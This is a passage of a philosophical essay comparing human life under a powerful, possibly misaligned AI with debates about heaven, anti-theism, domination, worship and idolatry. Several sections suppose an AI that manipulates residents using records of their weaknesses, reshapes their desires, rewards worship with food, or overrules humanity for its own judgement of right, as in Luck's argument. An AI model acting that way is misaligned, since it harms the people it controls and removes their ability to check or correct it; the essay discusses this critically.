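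In *Salvation in Heaven?*, Nagasawa, Oppy and Trakakis (2004) doubt that anyone has ever died with a character that made evil choices impossible, or with one formed entirely by her own free choices. Pawl and Timpe suggest that people could finish forming their characters in purgatory. But if a person can form her whole character after death, life on earth seems unnecessary, which is also a problem for Hick's reply about children who die young. If God mostly forms her character himself in purgatory, the result depends less on her own choices, and Ribeiro would ask whether she is still the same person.

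In *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, Matheson (2017) rejects the idea that people in heaven could be free because of choices they made earlier, and argues that they can sin. Pawl and Timpe still explain better than the compatibilists why a good God would want people to live on earth first. Their explanation works best for people like Teresa, who live long enough to become good through their own decisions.

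### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks a similar question about a heaven made by technology. He assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, so he is not describing AI custody. In his world, nobody needs to work, and no practical task requires human effort. People can also change their own bodies, moods and desires at will.

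Boredom would be easy to cure, since anyone could choose to feel fascinated. Bostrom worries more about whether people would still have anything worth doing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he suggests that they could appreciate art and scientific truths already discovered by others. Once they had exhausted the profound truths, they could still enjoy a cup of tea, and the 162,330th cup might be as good as the one they drank a century before, which is also Fischer's reply to Williams. Climbing Everest would still be worth doing too, because having a machine carry them to the top would defeat the purpose.

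For people who want to make a difference to someone else, Bostrom suggests that one person could vow to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber a real reason to reach the summit. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes such an arrangement as a "gift of purpose" from a friend. Unlike the purposes that Baier found degrading, it comes from an equal, and the climber can refuse it. But the friend invents the need so that the climber can meet it, and Astral Codex Ten describes the idea as gimmicky. Bostrom's better examples are religious rituals and promises to the dead. A robot cannot fast on someone's behalf, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

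Bostrom thinks even parenting might lose its purpose. If an artificial nanny could raise a child better, parents who raised the child themselves would be doing some harm. This assumes that it doesn't matter who provides the care. A man in hospital would rather see his brother than a stranger who is better at conversation, and a daughter may want her father to read to her even if a machine reads more expressively. People could still need one another in this way however capable machines became.

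Astral Codex Ten doubts that the activities Bostrom leaves for people would survive. If a computer could predict exactly how much a person with given genes and training would eventually lift, few people would care about weightlifting competitions. If superhuman intelligence established which religion was true, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. The review also raises the question of how people could pray if they had no unmet needs. Aquinas had an answer, since he listed praise among the things that follow from seeing God, and praise is a form of prayer without a request. It is harder to see how people could sincerely repent if they could remove their desire to do wrong.

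The same review prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly: setting aside areas where the machines will not help. A climber who fell there would really die, which would restore the danger, but someone would have to decide whether to rescue a fallen climber who changed her mind and called for help.

On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom writes for people much like himself. The book has little to offer people from other periods, who might have wanted honour, conquest or countless descendants. Hanson also thinks people like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control of such a world for long. In the Arena review, Ginevra Davis argues that people who could alter themselves so easily would not stay recognisably human. If so, they would escape the boredom Williams describes only by facing his second problem, and we would have little reason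 to think of their utopia as ours.

### When the provider is not the good enjoyed

A man who wants his brother to visit him in hospital cares who comes as well as what the visitor brings. The giver matters much more in the heaven Aquinas and Gregory describe, because what God gives people there is himself. People living in AI custody would want the food, medicine and warm houses, but they would have no reason to want the AI itself. They would lose nothing they cared about if another machine took over the deliveries.

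The residents' life would therefore resemble Barnes's heaven more than Aquinas's. They could still have friends, bodies and music, all of which Aquinas thought fitting for human beings. These are real goods, and someone who doesn't believe in God may think they are the best people have ever had. Nor would the residents need an infinite good to avoid boredom, at least if they lived for only eighty or ninety years, since Elina Makropulos took centuries to reach despair.

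Gregory of Nyssa thought that people found more goodness as they came closer to God, whose goodness is inexhaustible. An AI might also be inexhaustible in some respects. A curious person could study it all her life without learning everything it could teach her about mathematics, and this would be worthwhile in the way that science already is. But if the AI were misaligned, coming to know it better might only show her more clearly how little it cared about her.

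The AI might also change people so that they wanted only what it provided. Brown's believer, like Benedict's monk, wants to be changed, but the residents would not have asked for it. The AI might give them whatever desires were easiest to satisfy. If it prevented crime by keeping everyone away from temptation, the residents would be no better as people than Smith was when his wife watched over him.

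The blessed also know that their happiness will last, because they trust the God who gives it. The residents could not be sure of keeping what they had, so by Augustine's reasoning they would not be perfectly happy even with unlimited comfort.

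## The view that an all-powerful overseer would make life worse

The atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel hoped there was no God. In 1997 he wrote, "I don't want the universe to be like that." Nagel said little about his reasons, but in *Should We Want God to Exist?* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane argued that he might be right. Kahane used the term anti-theism for the view that it would be worse, for the world or for some people, if God existed.

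### Whether God exists and whether that would be good

Anti-theism is a claim about value, so people can accept or reject it whether or not they believe God exists. Kraay and Dragos (2013) point out in *On Preferring God's Non-Existence* that atheists disagree about it. Kahane counts Albert Camus among those who thought God's existence would be good, whereas Christopher Hitchens compared God to a despot who would watch everyone constantly and convict them of thought-crime. A believer could also be an anti-theist, though it is hard to think of an example.

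An anti-theist can grant that God would be perfectly good and still think that living under him would make life worse in some ways. Anti-theism therefore differs from the argument from evil, which holds that a good God would not allow so much suffering and so probably doesn't exist.

Impersonal anti-theism holds that God's existence would make the world as a whole worse, and personal anti-theism holds that it would make some people's lives worse. A woman might think that God would improve the world, because murder victims would get justice, but make her own life worse. Someone else might think that she would lose something, such as privacy, but still be better off overall. According to Kraay and Dragos, Kahane argued in 2011 that a world with God would be much worse in some ways and that some people would be far worse off overall, but he doubted that the world would be worse on balance.

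Many theists think God exists necessarily, which would make a world without him impossible. It is unclear how anyone could compare the actual world with an impossible one, but people seem to make such comparisons. A woman may judge that her life is far better than it would have been in the Middle Ages, even if nobody born then could have been her. Kraay and Dragos doubt that this example solves the problem, but like Kahane they assume that worlds with and without God can be compared.

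### Privacy, independence and equal standing

Like Zagzebski, Kahane thinks nobody could have full privacy from an all-knowing God. Penner (2015) develops Kahane's case in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument* and explains why this lack of privacy might matter. People ordinarily choose whom to tell about themselves and how much to reveal, but they would have no such choice with God. He would know their every passing nasty thought, including some they had barely noticed. In *On Preferring that God Not Exist (or that God Exist)*, a 2014 dialogue by Stephen T. Davis, the character William compares this to having voyeurs at the window.

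God's existence would also limit independence. Most people see running their own lives as part of being an adult. But if God created them, he decided what it would mean for them to flourish, and many believers think they also owe him gratitude and obedience. Kahane adds that nobody could have full moral equality, because everyone would be a subordinate with a part to play in God's plan.

His other examples are solitude and understanding. Nobody could get away from a God who is present everywhere. People also could not fully understand a universe with an infinite being in it, and if God worked miracles, some events would have no natural explanation.

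In a later paper, *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, Kahane explains that God does nothing wrong by knowing people's secrets, because God cannot help being all-knowing. People still lose their privacy because of what God is.

### A life that could lose its meaning

Kahane thinks the best defence of Nagel's wish concerns people who have built their lives around these goods. Suppose a woman escaped a controlling family and has arranged her life since so that she answers to nobody. If she learned that she had always been under God's authority, she might feel that her life's main project had been impossible from the start. Kahane suggests that some people's lives would lose their meaning if God existed, whereas religious thinkers often claim that life would have no meaning without God.

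Penner turns the suggestion into an argument about the goods a person thinks she must pursue or obtain to have a meaningful life.

1. If God's existence would keep her from some of those goods, it would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life.
2. If it would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life, it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.
3. God's existence would keep her from some of those goods.
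4. So it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.

The first premise is true by definition, since these are the goods she considers necessary. Klaas Kraay offered Penner a counterexample to the second premise. If God's existence would make a mother's life meaningless but guarantee her children eternal bliss, it would seem selfish of her to wish that God did not exist.

Penner replies that the children's bliss might itself give her life meaning, and that if it did not, a perfectly good God would be unlikely to secure their happiness by ruining her life. But this second reply is also a problem for the argument he is defending, because if a good God would never make anyone's life meaningless, the woman who escaped her family has nothing to fear from God either.

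Penner himself rejects the argument, partly because people are often wrong about what would make their lives meaningful. A man may achieve everything he ever wanted and find that it makes his life less worth living. The woman's preference would fit her beliefs, but if God exists, she might still be able to live a meaningful life she had not imagined.

Kirk Lougheed answered in 2017 with an objective version of the argument, which concerns what makes a life meaningful rather than what someone thinks would. People's mistakes about their own lives don't undermine this version. But the anti-theist now has to show that some people's lives can't have meaning without the goods God rules out, which is much harder than showing that some people believe this.

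Penner also objects that God's existence rules out only complete privacy, independence and solitude, and that people may be better off with a good deal of each than with an unlimited amount. Nobody is completely independent anyway, since everyone begins life relying on other people and many end it that way. According to Metz, Penner argued in a later paper that a lack of complete independence is therefore no reason to prefer a world without God.

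Relying on parents is different from being subordinate to God, though, because children usually grow up to be their parents' equals. Penner admits that permanent subordination is probably the most troubling of the drawbacks. He replies that people are poor judges of their own good, so it is an open question whether complete autonomy would be more valuable than the rule of a perfect being. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to have proved anti-theism, but Kahane could still be right about some people.

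### Whether God's goodness would make up for the costs

People fear being found out mainly because others might use the information against them. Penner points out that a perfectly good God would never do that, and suggests that having a God who knew the worst about you and loved you anyway would be better than having privacy. On this view, God wrongs nobody by knowing them, or by ruling them if he rules only for good.

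This shows that God's knowledge would be harmless, but people might still lose something. Metz observes that in the most meaningful friendships, people choose to reveal who they are, and nobody could choose to reveal anything to God. Michael Tooley has replied that if it were wrong for God to know people's thoughts, God would make sure not to know them. God could still count as omniscient if omniscience meant knowing everything he may permissibly know.

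Kraay and Dragos argue more generally from a principle many philosophers accept, that a perfectly good God would permit an evil only to secure a greater good or prevent a worse evil. Any evils that came with God's existence would then have to be worth it, so Kraay and Dragos conclude that Kahane established neither of his claims. Other philosophers have extended the argument from the world as a whole to each person's life. Lougheed accepts the reasoning but does not consider it conclusive, because some theists reject the principle.

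Kahane replies that the principle compares the wrong things. God could decide whether to create people, but not whether he himself existed. Kahane illustrates this with made-up amounts of value.

| | People exist | No people exist |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 10 | 5 |
| God does not exist | 14 | 1 |

God does well to create people, because doing so raises the world's value from 5 to 10. A world with people but no God would be better still, at 14, but God could not have brought that about, so he has done nothing wrong. Similarly, parents may knowingly have a child whose life will include some hardship, and they haven't wronged her just because someone can imagine an easier life.

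Kahane argues that eternal happiness may not outweigh the loss of privacy and status, because those losses would also last forever and some people might reasonably refuse to trade their standing for any amount of happiness. His reply shows that God's goodness does not by itself refute anti-theism, though the numbers in the table are only an illustration and are not evidence that anti-theism is true. He accepts that the case for God making the world better overall is still promising. He is more confident that God's existence would make some people worse off, at least among those who have not suffered the worst evils.

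### Servility and sacrifice

Metz distinguishes things that fail to give a life meaning from things that take meaning away, and calls the second kind anti-matter. Someone who oversleeps by an hour wastes a chance to do something meaningful, while someone who spends that hour torturing a stranger makes her life less meaningful than it was. Metz thinks God's existence would take meaning away if it forced people to be servile. The indignity would remain even if God punished nobody and those who obeyed him did well.

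The usual reply is that God would leave people the kinds of freedom that matter. Metz mentions another reply, that people might gain more meaning from being part of God's plan for good to triumph over evil than they lose by depending on him. Metz reaches no firm verdict, partly because philosophers have hardly begun to work out how to compare amounts of meaning. He also warns that if God makes greater meaning possible, God may also make possible greater "anti-matter", Metz's term for what detracts from a life's meaning, since disappointing God could be worse than disappointing anyone else.

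Some philosophers also argue that self-sacrifice would mean more in a world without God. Suppose a mother endures great pain to spare her son from suffering. If God compensates everyone for undeserved harm, she loses nothing in the end, and her son would have lost nothing without her help.

Metz suggests that it can matter who does a good deed, even if someone else would have done it. A mother wants to raise her son with love herself, even if she knows that a devoted stepmother would otherwise do it. This explains why helping her son could still be meaningful, but not how she could make a real sacrifice. Metz adds that sacrifice may not be what matters, because it seems more meaningful to save two people without suffering than to save one and suffer for it.

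### The slave with a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the republican tradition in political thought, argues that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with him. Suppose a slave has a kind master who never beats him, lets him choose his work and gives him money to spend at the market. On Pettit's view the slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow, and so the slave has to watch the master's moods and stay in favour. Pettit also gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes but still holds the reins.

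For Pettit, freedom therefore requires the absence of domination. He defines one party as dominating another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains that interference is arbitrary in this sense when the person subject to it has no control over it. Kind interference can therefore be arbitrary, while a speed limit need not be if drivers can challenge it in court and vote out the people who set it.

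Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without having to grovel. A slave fails it with his master even if they are fond of each other, while a poor citizen can pass it with a rich one if the law protects them both.

### Sparrow on friendly AI and Luck's reply

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once remarked that, if people were lucky, superintelligent machines might keep them as pets. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the machines were friendly. Luck presents Sparrow's argument roughly as follows.

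1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, they must not be under domination.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, because it could interfere in their choices and they could not control it.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow considers an AI that consults people and does what they ask. He argues that a government that listens to its citizens is compatible with their freedom only because they could overthrow it if it stopped listening. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even if it had always been kind, people would not be free, because they would still depend on it staying kind.

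Luck replied in the same journal, *AI & Society*, by applying the argument to God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could remove him, and nobody could deal with him as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises and thinks God is similar in these respects should hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept.

A believer might answer that God, unlike the slave's master, cannot turn cruel, because he is good by nature. Believers would then lack the slave's reason for anxiety. But Pettit defines domination in terms of control, and people have no more control over a God who cannot do wrong than over one who chooses not to. The believer has to either accept that God dominates people but deny that domination is always bad, or reject Pettit's account.

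Luck accepts that God or a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which technology has made humans so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might build a rival AI. If humanity's AI could never act against human interests, it would let the slaughter happen. An AI that could overrule people would stop it, and Luck thinks this AI would plainly be better. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have under a power that interferes only when it is right to do so.

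Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power over their children that the children can't control, because without it the children would lose intimacy and adequate care. Luck grants that adults differ from children and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

Luck's examples show that people can have good reason to want someone to overrule them, but they give less support to a ruler nobody could check. Stopping the war would require power over armies and spacecraft, but not over where people live or what they teach their children. Courts and neighbours can restrain parents, and most children eventually leave home. Luck could reply that an AI strong enough to stop humanity's armies would be too strong for anyone to limit. If so, people would have to decide whether preventing such a war was worth living under the AI's power in everything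 else.

Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, so his defence does not cover AI custody. A misaligned AI would be the wrong kind, because it might interfere for reasons unrelated to what is right.

### Costs that grow or shrink under an AI

Kahane can excuse God because God could not help existing or knowing everything. An AI in charge of a town, by contrast, would have chosen to install its cameras, and its builders could have decided not to build it. A resident who missed her privacy would be missing something people once had, rather than wishing for an impossible world, and she could blame the people whose decisions led to its loss.

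Penner's answer about privacy also fails for an unloving AI. Such an AI might use what it knew about the residents to steer them, or keep records of their weaknesses in case they became useful. A resident who had once written a cruel letter could not take comfort in thinking that the AI knew the worst of her and loved her anyway.

The AI might also make people less equal. Kings and peasants depend equally on God, but a particular company or government would have built the AI, and its goals might partly reflect what a few executives and engineers wanted. Even if the builders later lost control, people in other countries would live with the results of choices they had no part in. If the AI still favoured its builders' families, everyone else would rank below those families as well as below the AI.

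Other harms would be smaller with a superintelligent AI than with God. The AI might not be able to read thoughts, though it could probably guess many of them from what people said and did. A shepherd on a hillside without sensors could be alone in a way that nobody can be if God is everywhere. The AI would also be part of nature, so its actions would have natural explanations even if no human could follow them. Because it could not compensate anyone after death, a woman who died saving a child from a fire would have made a real sacrifice.

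The AI would have power over people but would not own them. It did not create humanity, so it would have none of the claims to obedience that believers think God has as their creator. The residents might owe it some thanks for the food, but hardly a lifetime of service, especially if it had taken away their means of feeding themselves. A resident who hid part of her harvest from it would be taking a risk, but the AI would have no right to her obedience.

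## What makes a being worthy of worship

Many believers think they owe God worship as well as thanks and obedience, and that nothing else deserves worship. A being is worthy of worship if its qualities make worship a fitting response, not just a prudent one. Philosophers disagree about which qualities those are, and some doubt that any being could have them.

### How worship differs from fear, awe and gratitude

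Worship usually includes simpler attitudes such as fear, gratitude, obedience and awe, each of which can occur without it. A sailor fears a storm and thanks the lifeboat crew who rescue him, and a soldier may obey a sergeant he despises. The Black Death was terrifying and mysterious, but nobody wants to worship it. The American philosopher James Rachels points out in *God and Moral Autonomy* that people feel awe at an eclipse or a performance of *King Lear* without worshipping either.

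In *The grounds of worship*, Bayne and Nagasawa (2006) doubt that any one attitude defines worship. In typical cases, the worshipper feels awe, humility and often love towards something she considers holy, more powerful than herself and morally better. The less a case resembles this, the less clearly it counts as worship. Devil worshippers, for example, presumably don't think the devil is morally better than they are. Worship also seems to need an object that can act, although the ancient Pythagoreans supposedly worshipped numbers. People who worship rocks and trees think of them as agents of a kind.

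Rachels explains worship as a commitment to a role. An English prince accepts a role when he kneels before the queen and swears loyalty. The ceremony would work just as well if she broke an egg into his palm instead of crowning him, as long as everyone understood what it meant. A worshipper similarly accepts the role of God's child, which governs the rest of her life. Because this role places her below God, worship, unlike love, cannot be mutual between two people unless one of them is mistaken about their own standing.

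Most monotheists think people should worship only God, but many of them also venerate saints. To reconcile these, they could say that worship differs in kind from veneration, or that people may worship lesser beings as long as they worship God more. Bayne and Nagasawa suspect that most would give the first answer, but have seen no satisfactory account of the difference.

Bayne and Nagasawa distinguish the claim that it is reasonable to worship God from the claim that people have a duty to. A visitor to Florence can agree that Michelangelo's *David* deserves admiration without thinking she has a duty to admire it. Bayne and Nagasawa criticise only the claim about duty, so a quality that doesn't create a duty to worship might still make worship fitting.

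### Creation and rescue

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks people should worship God because God made them and keeps them in existence. He argues that we ought to acknowledge the people we meet, especially our benefactors, in a way that reflects who they are. He thinks a smile may be enough for a neighbour, but worship is the only appropriate response to the source of all being.

Bayne and Nagasawa reply that creating someone may not benefit her, since otherwise she would not have existed, and so would not have been worse off. If creating people did benefit them, we would have a reason to have as many children as possible, which few people believe. They concede that this argument isn't decisive. But some lives are so painful that the people living them curse the day they were born, as Job does in the Bible. Marilyn McCord Adams has argued that God must make every life good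 on the whole, and that union with him after death could do this even for people who suffered terribly.

Even if creation is a benefit, it seems to call for gratitude, which is only part of worship. Children owe their parents a great deal, but not worship. A theist can answer that parents only begin a life, whereas God is the reason anything exists. That makes people's dependence on God much deeper, but it doesn't explain why they should respond with worship instead of deeper gratitude.

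In *Reasons for worship*, Crowe (2007) argues that the Christian God has redeemed people, which is better than having created them. Following early Christian writers, Crowe takes redemption to mean that God became human so that humans could share in his goodness and immortality. Crowe thinks this could not be a mixed blessing, as existence may be. He also cites Aquinas's view that religion belongs to justice, the virtue of giving others what one owes them.

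Crowe's argument avoids the problem of miserable lives, at least for those whom God redeems. On Calvin's view God saves only some people, so the others would not owe him worship for redemption. A patient owes lifelong thanks to a surgeon who saves her life, but not worship, so Crowe would also have to explain why a greater rescue calls for worship and not just more gratitude.

Crowe also appeals to the biblical commandment to love, fear and serve God. If God is morally perfect and always wills what is best, his command is good evidence that people should worship him, but it doesn't explain what makes him worthy of worship. Brown and Nagasawa (2005) argue that nobody could comply with such a command, because an order cannot motivate genuine worship. Crowe's opponents replied in the same year that his reasons were no more persuasive than the ones they had already rejected.

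### Supreme excellence

The American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams thinks worship acknowledges God's supreme excellence as well as the benefits he gives. That excellence usually includes perfect goodness, knowledge and power. Bayne and Nagasawa think that worshipping God for his power or knowledge "seems to smack of fascism". Goodness is a better reason for worship, but when we meet someone much better than ourselves, we should admire them and try to follow their example, not worship them.

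Critics of the view that excellence is the reason for worship imagine a second being, God\*, with every excellence that God has. On that view, people would have to worship both, and many monotheists would refuse. *Worship and threshold obligations* argues that the major criticism of the view fails, so excellence could create a duty to worship. Perhaps the duty begins only when excellence is complete, much as water grows hotter but boils only at a certain temperature. That would explain why very good people don't deserve worship, but not why perfection makes such a difference.

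Crowe thinks comparing God to good people is misleading. Gregory of Nyssa, whose idea of an endless heaven depended on God's inexhaustible goodness, believed that this goodness was beyond human understanding. An earlier theologian, Origen, compared God's superiority to the sun's superiority over a flickering candle. Crowe concludes that divine and human goodness are so far apart that they are not the same property, so we cannot infer how people should treat God from how they should treat good humans.

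In 1865, John Stuart Mill attacked the theologian Henry Mansel's argument that people could not judge God by human moral standards, because goodness in God might not be what it is in people. Mill replied that the word "good" would then lose its ordinary meaning, and that praising God for being good would be flattery. He wrote that he would go to hell rather than call a being good that was not good in the ordinary sense.

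Mill accepted that God's goodness could be infinite, as long as it was still goodness. Origen's comparison of the sun and a candle fits this view better than Crowe's comparison does, because both give light and differ only in how much. If God's goodness were nothing like ours, believers would have no reason to admire it. But if it is the same kind, other beings can have some of it, and it remains hard to say why the greatest amount deserves worship when lesser amounts deserve only admiration.

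### Holiness and awe

Bayne and Nagasawa think the most attractive version of the appeal to excellence is based on holiness. But they object that holiness is mysterious, and that religious people call some human beings holy without worshipping them. The German Lutheran theologian Rudolf Otto tried to describe holiness in *The Idea of the Holy* (1917). He asked readers who could not recall a moment of deep religious feeling to read no further.

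Otto used the word "numinous" for what remains of the holy when we set aside its moral meaning. People experience it as a mystery that both frightens and attracts them. They also sense an overwhelming power that makes them feel like nothing, as when Abraham calls himself dust and ashes before God. Otto thought Schleiermacher's feeling of dependence came close to this, but he objected that Schleiermacher had started from people's awareness of themselves. Otto believed the feeling was a response to something outside them.

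Otto thought reverence required more than awe at overwhelming power. Religion, in his view, had begun with a dread like the shudder people feel at a ghost story. To revere the numinous, people must also recognise in it a worth that gives it a right to their homage. He called this worth the august and distinguished it from the happiness people hope to gain from God. In the Book of Revelation, the elders around God's throne call him worthy to receive glory, and Otto took them to mean much more than that nobody could resist God.

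This describes how reverence feels, but not how to tell whether its object deserves it. People at a dictator's rally may feel very small and be certain that he has a right to their devotion.

### Whether power gives a right to rule

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes derived God's right to rule from God's irresistible power, and denied that it came from creating people or from the gratitude they owed him. Hobbes thought humans need governments based on agreement because they are roughly equal in strength, and that a man too powerful to resist would have had a natural right to rule everyone else. He cited God's answer to Job, in which God doesn't accuse Job of any sin but asks where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth.

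In an essay on justice written at the start of the eighteenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued against treating justice as the will of the strongest. If it were, he wrote, powerful people would be just in proportion to their power, which experience contradicts. There would also be no point in praising God for acting justly, since anything he did would count as just. Leibniz imagined an evil being powerful enough to be master of the world, and argued that it would still be evil even if people had to honour it in the hope that it would harm them less.

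Hobbes could reply that he used "natural right" to mean only a freedom to act, so a being with a natural right to rule breaks no obligation by ruling. But a right of that kind gives the being's subjects no reason to revere it. Hobbes himself defined worship as the outward signs of honour, and people can kneel to a conqueror they privately despise.

### Rewards for worship

Leibniz's example shows that people can have an excellent reason to honour something that doesn't deserve it. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discussed a similar case in 2004, in which a demon will punish people severely unless they admire him. People would be wise to admire him if they could, but the threat doesn't make him any more admirable.

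Philosophers call a threat like this the wrong kind of reason for an attitude, because it concerns the benefits of having the attitude rather than the attitude's object, such as the courage of a person one admires. If someone offered you a million pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain, you would have a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. In the same way, a reward for worship can make worship prudent without making the being that offers it any worthier.

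Some believers say that people should worship God because he will punish them if they don't. Others say, with Augustine, that human hearts are restless until they rest in God. Bayne and Nagasawa find the second claim more appealing, but they point out that it might show only that people need to worship something. They compare worship to an apology. Someone who has offended a friend may feel better after apologising, but should apologise to repair the friendship, not to feel better. A believer can agree, and say that worship brings happiness only to those who worship God for his own sake. But then the happiness depends on God being worthy of worship, so it can't explain why he is worthy.

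### Rachels and Quinn on moral autonomy

Rachels argued in 1971 that no being could deserve worship. In his view, a moral agent has to act on principles that she can approve of on reflection. She may sometimes follow advice blindly, for instance when she has no time to think, but she can't make a general policy of obeying someone whatever her conscience tells her. Rachels thinks that worship involves such a policy. He treats "God" as a title, like "king", and holds that anyone who gives a being that title accepts that it has an unlimited claim on her obedience.

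1. If any being is God, it must be a fitting object of worship.
2. No being could be a fitting object of worship, because worship requires people to give up their role as autonomous moral agents.
3. So there is no God.

Rachels argues that worshippers are committed to giving up their autonomy if God ever requires it, even if God tells them simply to follow their consciences. He also answers the objection that people lose nothing by obeying a perfectly good God, since such a God never commands anything wrong. He replies that nobody can tell whether a being is perfectly good without first judging its commands, and that a command that seems wrong is a reason to doubt that the being is God.

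Quinn (1975), in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy*, used much the same point against him. According to Roberts's review of *Essays in the Philosophy of Religion*, Quinn distinguished putting conditions on one's obedience to God from putting conditions on what one accepts as God's command. Suppose a man hears a voice telling him to kill his son. He can be ready to obey God in everything and still conclude that the voice isn't God's, since a morally perfect being could not command anything wrong. Or he might decide that God did give the order and that his own sense of right and wrong is mistaken. Quinn thinks he would still be acting autonomously, because he would be following his own judgement about whom to trust.

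Quinn's reply works well in the first case. In the second, the man overrules his conscience about killing his child, and if he did that routinely, he would seem to have little autonomy left. Ruloff (2025), in *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God*, raises this objection against the philosopher Frederick Choo, who compares obeying God with deferring to experts. A patient may stop smoking because his doctor tells him to, but he can always ask why, check her answer or complain. Worshippers, according to Ruloff, submit to God unconditionally.

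It is doubtful that all worshippers give God unquestioning obedience. In Genesis, Abraham bargains with God over the city of Sodom, and persuades him to spare it if it contains ten righteous people instead of fifty. Rachels mentions the story but emphasises how apologetic Abraham is. Many Jews regard arguing with God as part of their faith. If worship can include protest, Rachels's argument shows only that no being deserves unquestioning obedience.

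### A simulator and a superintelligence

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the possibility that our universe is a computer simulation. Whoever ran it would have created everything we know, might be able to see all of it and could change it at will. People would vanish if this simulator switched off the computer, so their continued existence would depend on the simulator. But the simulator could be a teenager who runs universes for fun. Chalmers sees no reason to worship such a being. He would admire a perfectly good God, but he would not worship one either.

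A theist can reply that the teenager would also depend on God and that he lacks God's goodness. But if she accepts that the teenager deserves no worship, she can't also say that making and sustaining a universe is enough to deserve it.

A superintelligence would have a weaker claim to worship than the simulator, since it would not have created the universe or humanity. If it ended hunger because it cared about the hungry, people would have good reason to thank it, admire it and perhaps love it. Mill could call it good in the ordinary sense. But its help would be like the surgeon's on a vast scale, and its goodness would depend on training that could have gone differently. If only complete and unfailing goodness deserves worship, this AI would not deserve it.

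Quinn's defence of obedience would not apply to an AI either. A believer can reject a wicked command because God could not have given it. If a benevolent AI gave a wicked order by mistake, people would know the AI had given it, so they would have to judge the order itself. They could reasonably defer to the AI as Ruloff's patient defers to his doctor, provided they could still ask questions and refuse.

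Smuts (2012), in *The power to make others worship*, argues that no being worthy of worship could make others worship it, because doing so would violate their autonomy. A benevolent and highly persuasive superintelligence would therefore have a reason to discourage people from worshipping it.

People who saw what a misaligned AI could build might feel awe, and might feel as small as Otto's worshippers. But the AI would be supreme only in power and intelligence, and neither gives anyone a right to devotion. If it gave extra food to people who bowed to it, a mother with hungry children would have good reason to bow, just as the demon's victims have reason to admire him. Her children might grow up with the habit and come to feel real reverence, but they would be wrong about what the AI deserved.

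### Idolatry

In Judaism, Christianity and Islam, idolatry means worshipping images or, more broadly, giving anything else the devotion that belongs to God. Islam's word for this, *shirk*, means treating something as God's partner, and in the Qur'an it is among the gravest sins.

Idolatry can be wrong for different reasons. In *Idolatry* (1992), the Israeli philosophers Moshe Halbertal and Avishai Margalit contrast the prophets who treated it as a betrayal, like adultery, with the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who thought it came from false beliefs about God. Only someone who already owes God loyalty can betray him by worshipping an AI, but an atheist can also think it a mistake to treat a finite thing as if it deserved total devotion.

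The prophet Isaiah mocks a man who cuts down a tree, burns half of it to roast his dinner and prays to the other half to save him. Part of his point is that wood can't hear or help anyone. A superintelligence could do both, and people who prayed to it for food might well get some. Isaiah's charge that idols are useless would therefore not apply to it.

His other complaint is that the man bows down to something he made himself. This would apply to the people who built the AI and, less directly, to a society that paid for it and supplied the writing it learned from. Although a thing's origin doesn't settle how good it is, the complaint seems to hold even if the AI has far surpassed its makers. Parents whose children grow wiser and kinder than they are may be proud of them and take their advice, but they would be foolish to worship them.

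## Meaning under an indifferent or malevolent power

People have also believed in gods whom they thought selfish, inattentive or ignorant, and some who believed in a good God have come to doubt his goodness. A misaligned AI is more like the powers these people had in mind than like the God of classical theism. These people responded in very different ways, depending on what they thought the power was like.

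### Working for gods who need people

In a Babylonian poem from the seventeenth century BCE, the gods create humans to take over their work. In the translation in Livius' *The Epic of Atraḥasis*, the great gods force the lesser gods to dig the Tigris and the Euphrates. After forty years the lesser gods burn their tools and surround the house of Enlil, the god in charge. To settle the dispute, the great gods kill one god and mix his flesh and blood with clay to make people, who will "bear the yoke" instead. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the idea that humans exist to provide for the gods is common in Mesopotamian literature.

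The new workers multiply, and their noise keeps Enlil awake. He sends a plague, then drought and famine, and finally persuades the gods to send a flood. Another god, Enki, keeps helping the humans. In the fuller translation on the website *Atrakhasis*, he tells them to stop praying to their own gods and take an offering to the god of the plague, who is so embarrassed by the gift that he relents. Before the flood, Enki warns a man called Atrahasis to build a boat.

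The flood leaves the gods hungry and thirsty, since nobody is bringing them sacrifices. When Atrahasis makes an offering, they gather over it like flies. Tikva Frymer-Kensky, in an essay excerpted in COJS's *Atrahasis Epic*, says that the gods learn from their hunger that they need people. The gods let humanity survive but keep its numbers down through barrenness, infant death and priestesses who are forbidden to have children.

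The people in the poem know that their work matters, because the gods go hungry without it. But the gods never asked them to do it, so these people are in much the same position as Baier's man in livery. They have some power over the gods only because the gods need food and Enki takes the humans' side. Mesopotamians also had another idea of what made life good. *Religious Practice* quotes the advice given to the hero Gilgamesh to eat well, dance, wear clean clothes and enjoy his wife and child, because this is "the fulfillment of man".

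### Gods who take no interest

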